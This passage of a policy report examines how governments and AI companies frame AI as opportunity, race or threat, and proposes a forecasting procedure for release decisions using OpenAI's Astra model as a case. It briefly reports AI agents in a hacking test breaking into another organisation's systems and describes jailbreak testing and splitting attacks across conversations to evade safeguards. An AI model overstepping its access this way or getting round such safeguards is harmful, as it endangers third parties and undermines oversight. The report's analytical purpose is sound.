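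Anthropic has a partial safeguard against this. It must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, and its board and a separate trust must approve any decision that depends heavily on comparison with rivals.

### Governments change the title

In January 2025 the British government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which has 50 recommendations and a target of increasing public computing capacity for AI research twentyfold by 2030. A month later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, rather than on bias or free speech.

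The institute's work seems to have changed less than its new name suggests. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) found that the institute's plans still covered the loss of control over AI as well as harms people can already observe.

The US government's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, lists more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Despite the title, the actions include research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and testing the most advanced models for national security risks.

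The international AI summits have also dropped the word "safety" from their titles. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. But at the Seoul summit, which already lacked "safety" in its title, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for dangerous models.

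The British government has since returned to warnings. On 30 November 2026, in a statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He said AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal and doesn't yet bind anyone.

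In these British and American examples, the plans about opportunity and winning contain most of the targets and instructions to officials. The warnings have mostly led to institutes, voluntary promises and proposals. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which gives companies legal duties based on how risky their systems are.

### Fear of losing a race

Race framing is a kind of threat framing, because a government that wants to win a race is often afraid of what will happen if it loses, even if it sounds confident. Fear of losing is a reason to move faster, so a government that also fears AI itself will have reasons both to speed up and to slow down.

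*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, helps explain where the advice diverges. They work for ControlAI and Conjecture, two organisations worried about AI, and they sorted experts' statements into three groups. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect whoever first builds superintelligence to gain overwhelming military and economic power. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" expect equally fast progress but think humanity will lose control of the superintelligence. People who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economy or international politics.

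So the first two groups disagree mainly about whether the winner of the race could control what it built. Framing AI development as a race makes this question easy to forget.

Suppose a government thinks its side has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first if it moves carefully and a 70% chance if it races. Racing also leaves less time for safety work, which lowers the winner's chance of keeping control from 90% to 80%.

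| Outcome | Careful pace | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Own side wins and keeps control | 45% | 56% |
| Rival wins and keeps control | 45% | 24% |
| The winner loses control | 10% | 20% |

Racing lowers the chance of a rival's controlled victory by 21 percentage points but raises the chance of one for the planners' own side by only 11. The other 10 points go to the outcome in which the winner loses control. Racing is obviously better if the planners look only at who wins. When they also consider loss of control and count it as worth nothing, racing makes sense only if they value a rival's victory at less than 11/21, or about 52%, of their own. On these numbers, they should race if they think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction, but not if they think it would be merely unpleasant.

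The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. The missile gap is a reason to check the rival's strength especially carefully. Planners in a race should also watch for what happened at the newspapers Gilbert studied, where fear freed up money but made managers less willing to experiment.

### What each story leaves out

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three influential texts on AI: a warning about extinction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works; *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harm to marginalised communities. For each text, they asked what future the writers want, who they expect to win and lose, what role they give to science, and how much they think people can change.

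MIRI presents a choice between an international halt and extinction, which leaves little room for partial measures or for the harms AI already causes. Andreessen treats technology and free markets as the answer to every material problem and dismisses people who worry about safety or equality as "Luddites" or "communists". DAIR asks who benefits from a system and whether anyone should build it, but treats talk of extinction and abundance as distractions from present harm. A planner who relied only on DAIR's text would be as badly prepared for a sudden catastrophe as one who relied only on Andreessen's.

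All three texts present the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that this makes them deterministic, but that goes too far, because a forecast of what will happen unless people act is conditional. The history of futures studies suggests that conditional forecasts are more useful than unconditional ones. The texts are at fault for offering only one remedy each.

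The comparison also covers only one text for each group, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they can't show how such ideas reach policymakers. They would like governments to learn from the observed effects of AI and adjust their policies as they go. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can learn from a catastrophe that leaves no second chance. They reply that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, but leave open whether that will last.

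A set of scenarios can cover more than a manifesto. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, written in 2025 for policymakers, has five scenarios, which differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one actor or several control it. Each has two endings and a list of assumptions. In "Plateau", for instance, AI progress stalls. In one ending, AI is cheap and useful, and people have time to get used to it. In the other, a research group breaks the safeguards on a freely available model, and criminals use the unprotected versions for a wave of cyberattacks.

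A policymaker could use the two endings to test a ban on publishing very large models. In the ending with the cyberattacks, governments pass such a ban after the damage, so an earlier one might have helped. In the calmer ending, a ban could have removed some of the free models that keep prices low. A planner who read only one ending would miss either the reason for the ban or its drawback.

Some of the assumptions can now be checked. "Plateau" assumes that progress flattens by late 2026, but it has sped up. "Take-off", in which AI systems improve themselves, assumes that AI increases the overall pace of innovation by a factor of 1.5 by mid-2026. That is fairly close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues estimated a few months later. "Take-off" also assumes that companies will refuse any delay that might give rivals a six-month advantage. OpenAI delayed parts of its work in August 2026, but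 only for weeks, so the delay doesn't test that assumption.

The centre treats its figures as rough indications, so policymakers still have to decide how likely each scenario is before they divide a budget among the scenarios.

### A procedure for one decision

Organisations can use both hope and fear at different points in the same decision, and check the results. The release of GPT-6 Astra is a realistic case to work through.

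On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its hacking tests broke into another organisation's systems. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then strengthened its safeguards and decided to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the limits also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own software.

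Hopeful and fearful readers can describe the same test result differently. When researchers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking requests, it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A hopeful reader would emphasize that the failure rate fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%, while a fearful reader would emphasize that the model still failed about one time in twelve. Neither figure measures the chance of a serious attack, which also depends on OpenAI's other safeguards and on how hard attackers try. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but its announcement gave no probability.

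Suppose another company has a similar model and asks ten employees and five outsiders to help it decide. The hours in the table are rough guesses.

| Step | State of the evidence | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Private probabilities | Partly tested | 10 |
| Separate success and failure groups | Partly tested | 20 |
| A fixed list of futures | Only reasoned | 20 |
| Outsiders' forecasts | Partly tested | 40 |
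| Later scoring | Tested, but not on AI companies | 10 |
| Public message written separately | Only reasoned | 5 |

The staff begin by writing down probabilities before they discuss anything, so that the first or most senior speaker can't influence the rest. They consider three options and estimate both a harm and a benefit for each over the next six months. "Serious attack" needs an exact definition, such as one that causes over $100 million of damage and that investigators trace to the model. Suppose these are the median answers:

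| | Release everything now | Limit hacking tools to vetted defenders | Wait eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attack | 6% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Dangerous software flaws that defenders fix | 900 | 700 | 450 |

Releasing everything gets 200 more flaws fixed than the limited release but adds four percentage points of risk, or 50 fixes per point. The limited release gets 250 more fixed than waiting and adds half a point, or 500 fixes per point. If managers require at least 100 fixes for each extra point of risk, they should choose the limited release. They should set that minimum before they see the estimates, or they may adjust it to suit the option they already prefer.

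This step is partly tested. Forecasting tournaments have shown that people can give useful probabilities on difficult questions, but nobody has compared private and open estimates in an AI company's release decisions.

Next, the company randomly divides the ten people into two groups. One imagines that the release has led to a serious attack, the other that it has gone very well, and each explains why. The failure group has to include at least one cause that was the company's own fault, since people in the online premortem studies mostly blamed outside causes. This group might suggest that an attacker split a job into harmless-looking pieces across several conversations. The success group might realise that a good outcome depends on software maintainers having enough staff to fix all the flaws the model finds. The company could help pay for those staff.

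Then the groups swap lists, add to them and revise their probabilities privately. Students who considered both good and bad outcomes made the fullest predictions, but each student did both tasks. Splitting the tasks between groups is an untested variation, meant to keep the first list from influencing the second.

The staff then check their preferred option against the same list of futures that they use for every release. Dator's four types are a reasonable start:

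- **Growth:** several rivals release similar models and the advantage soon disappears.
- **Collapse:** an attack stops a country's payment system for a week.
- **Discipline:** the government allows only licensed users to have such models.
- **Transformation:** the model speeds up AI research so much that the safeguards are out of date within months.

The company should also list every danger in its rivals' frameworks, including those it normally leaves out. Nobody has tested whether a fixed list improves decisions about AI. The reason to use one is that people can't drop a future from it because that future is unpleasant or unfashionable.

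Outsiders give their own probabilities before they see the staff's. In the example, suppose their median estimate of the chance of a serious attack is 5% for the limited release and 2% for waiting. The limited release then adds three percentage points of risk for 250 fixes, or about 83 fixes per point. The managers had asked for at least 100, so by these estimates they should wait. They can reject the estimates, but they should write down why.

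AI companies have begun to bring in outsiders, though mainly to review safeguards and reasoning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. By contrast, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that company's policy, criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

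Chile's experience with independent budget forecasts supports using outside forecasters, but they need time. Anthropic gives its reviewers 30 days to comment, while OpenAI decided that Astra might be at the Critical level and released it 27 days later. A company that wants outside forecasts therefore has to invite forecasters before it knows whether it will need them.

After six months, somebody who did not work on the release scores the forecasts. One rare event is weak evidence of how accurate the forecasters are, so the company should add questions with quicker and less predictable answers, such as whether outside testers will find a general way around the safeguards within 30 days, or whether the monitoring system will wrongly stop more than 1% of legitimate tasks. If the company asked 20 such questions about each of five releases a year, it would have 100 scored forecasts annually. In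 the example at the start of the report, it took about 64 independent events to detect an error of 15 percentage points. Questions about the same release aren't fully independent, so the company might need a year or two to learn whether its staff are too hopeful or too fearful.

Scoring is the best supported of the six steps. Mandel and Barnes used it to find and reduce the Canadian analysts' underconfidence. But a company can't use scoring to learn what would have happened under the options it rejected.

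Finally, people other than the analysts write the public announcement, after the analysts have deposited their finished work where nobody can change it. The announcement can be as hopeful as the company likes, but an analyst checks that it doesn't contradict the estimates. This step rests on reasoning alone. If the same team writes the estimates and the announcement, it may start choosing estimates that will read well, much as several euro countries forecast deficits just inside the limit.

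### Using the procedure in government

Governments could use the same steps for a plan, a budget or a law. A government with a growth plan like Britain's could ask one group to imagine that it is 2030 and the new computing capacity has brought little benefit, and to explain why. A government with a plan to win a race, like America's, could state how far ahead it thinks its rival is, how sure it is, and what it would lose from a three-month delay. Outsiders could then challenge those estimates, in secret if necessary.

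A plan that warns about AI's dangers also needs to describe success in enough detail for officials to act on it. A ministry can't work out what to do from the goal "humans keep control of AI." A group that imagined the Manchester Compact working well in 2030 would have to specify who inspects the companies, what the inspectors examine and what happens when a company refuses.

### Costs and objections

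Time is the smallest drawback of these steps. They take about 105 person-hours in the example, and the company could finish most of them in a week if the outsiders were ready. A government facing an attack already under way should skip nearly all of them except the private probabilities.

Leaks are a more serious problem. If a company records a 2% chance of a serious attack, releases the model and then suffers the attack, lawyers and journalists will quote the figure. Staff who expect this may write 0.1% instead, or refuse to give a figure. Keeping individual answers anonymous and circulating only the medians would help. But complete secrecy would stop employees from checking what the company tells the public. Anthropic shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version omits something important.

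Morale could suffer too. Imagining failure lowers people's confidence in a plan, and a team that has worked on a model for a year may dislike imagining how it caused a disaster. The success exercise may offset some of this. Asking people for honest estimates and then visibly ignoring them would do more damage, so managers who have already made up their minds should not run the procedure.

People can also distort their answers to get the decision they want. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if staff care about their scores, and someone with shares in the company may care much more about the release. The outsiders' forecasts limit this problem, but outsiders have their own views about whether AI companies should slow down.

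A company can make its success and failure groups the same size without giving their findings equal weight. This addresses an objection that critics on the fearful side might raise, that equal groups create a false balance between unequal risks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people, and is expected to save 2,000 lives through better medicine. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, five times the expected gain, regardless of how long each group spent on its list. For irreversible harms, a company can also set a maximum acceptable probability before anyone estimates the benefits.

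The limit should apply to a probability that outsiders have also estimated, not to how frightening the scenario is. Otherwise, as an optimist could fairly object, anyone could block a release by imagining a terrible enough outcome.
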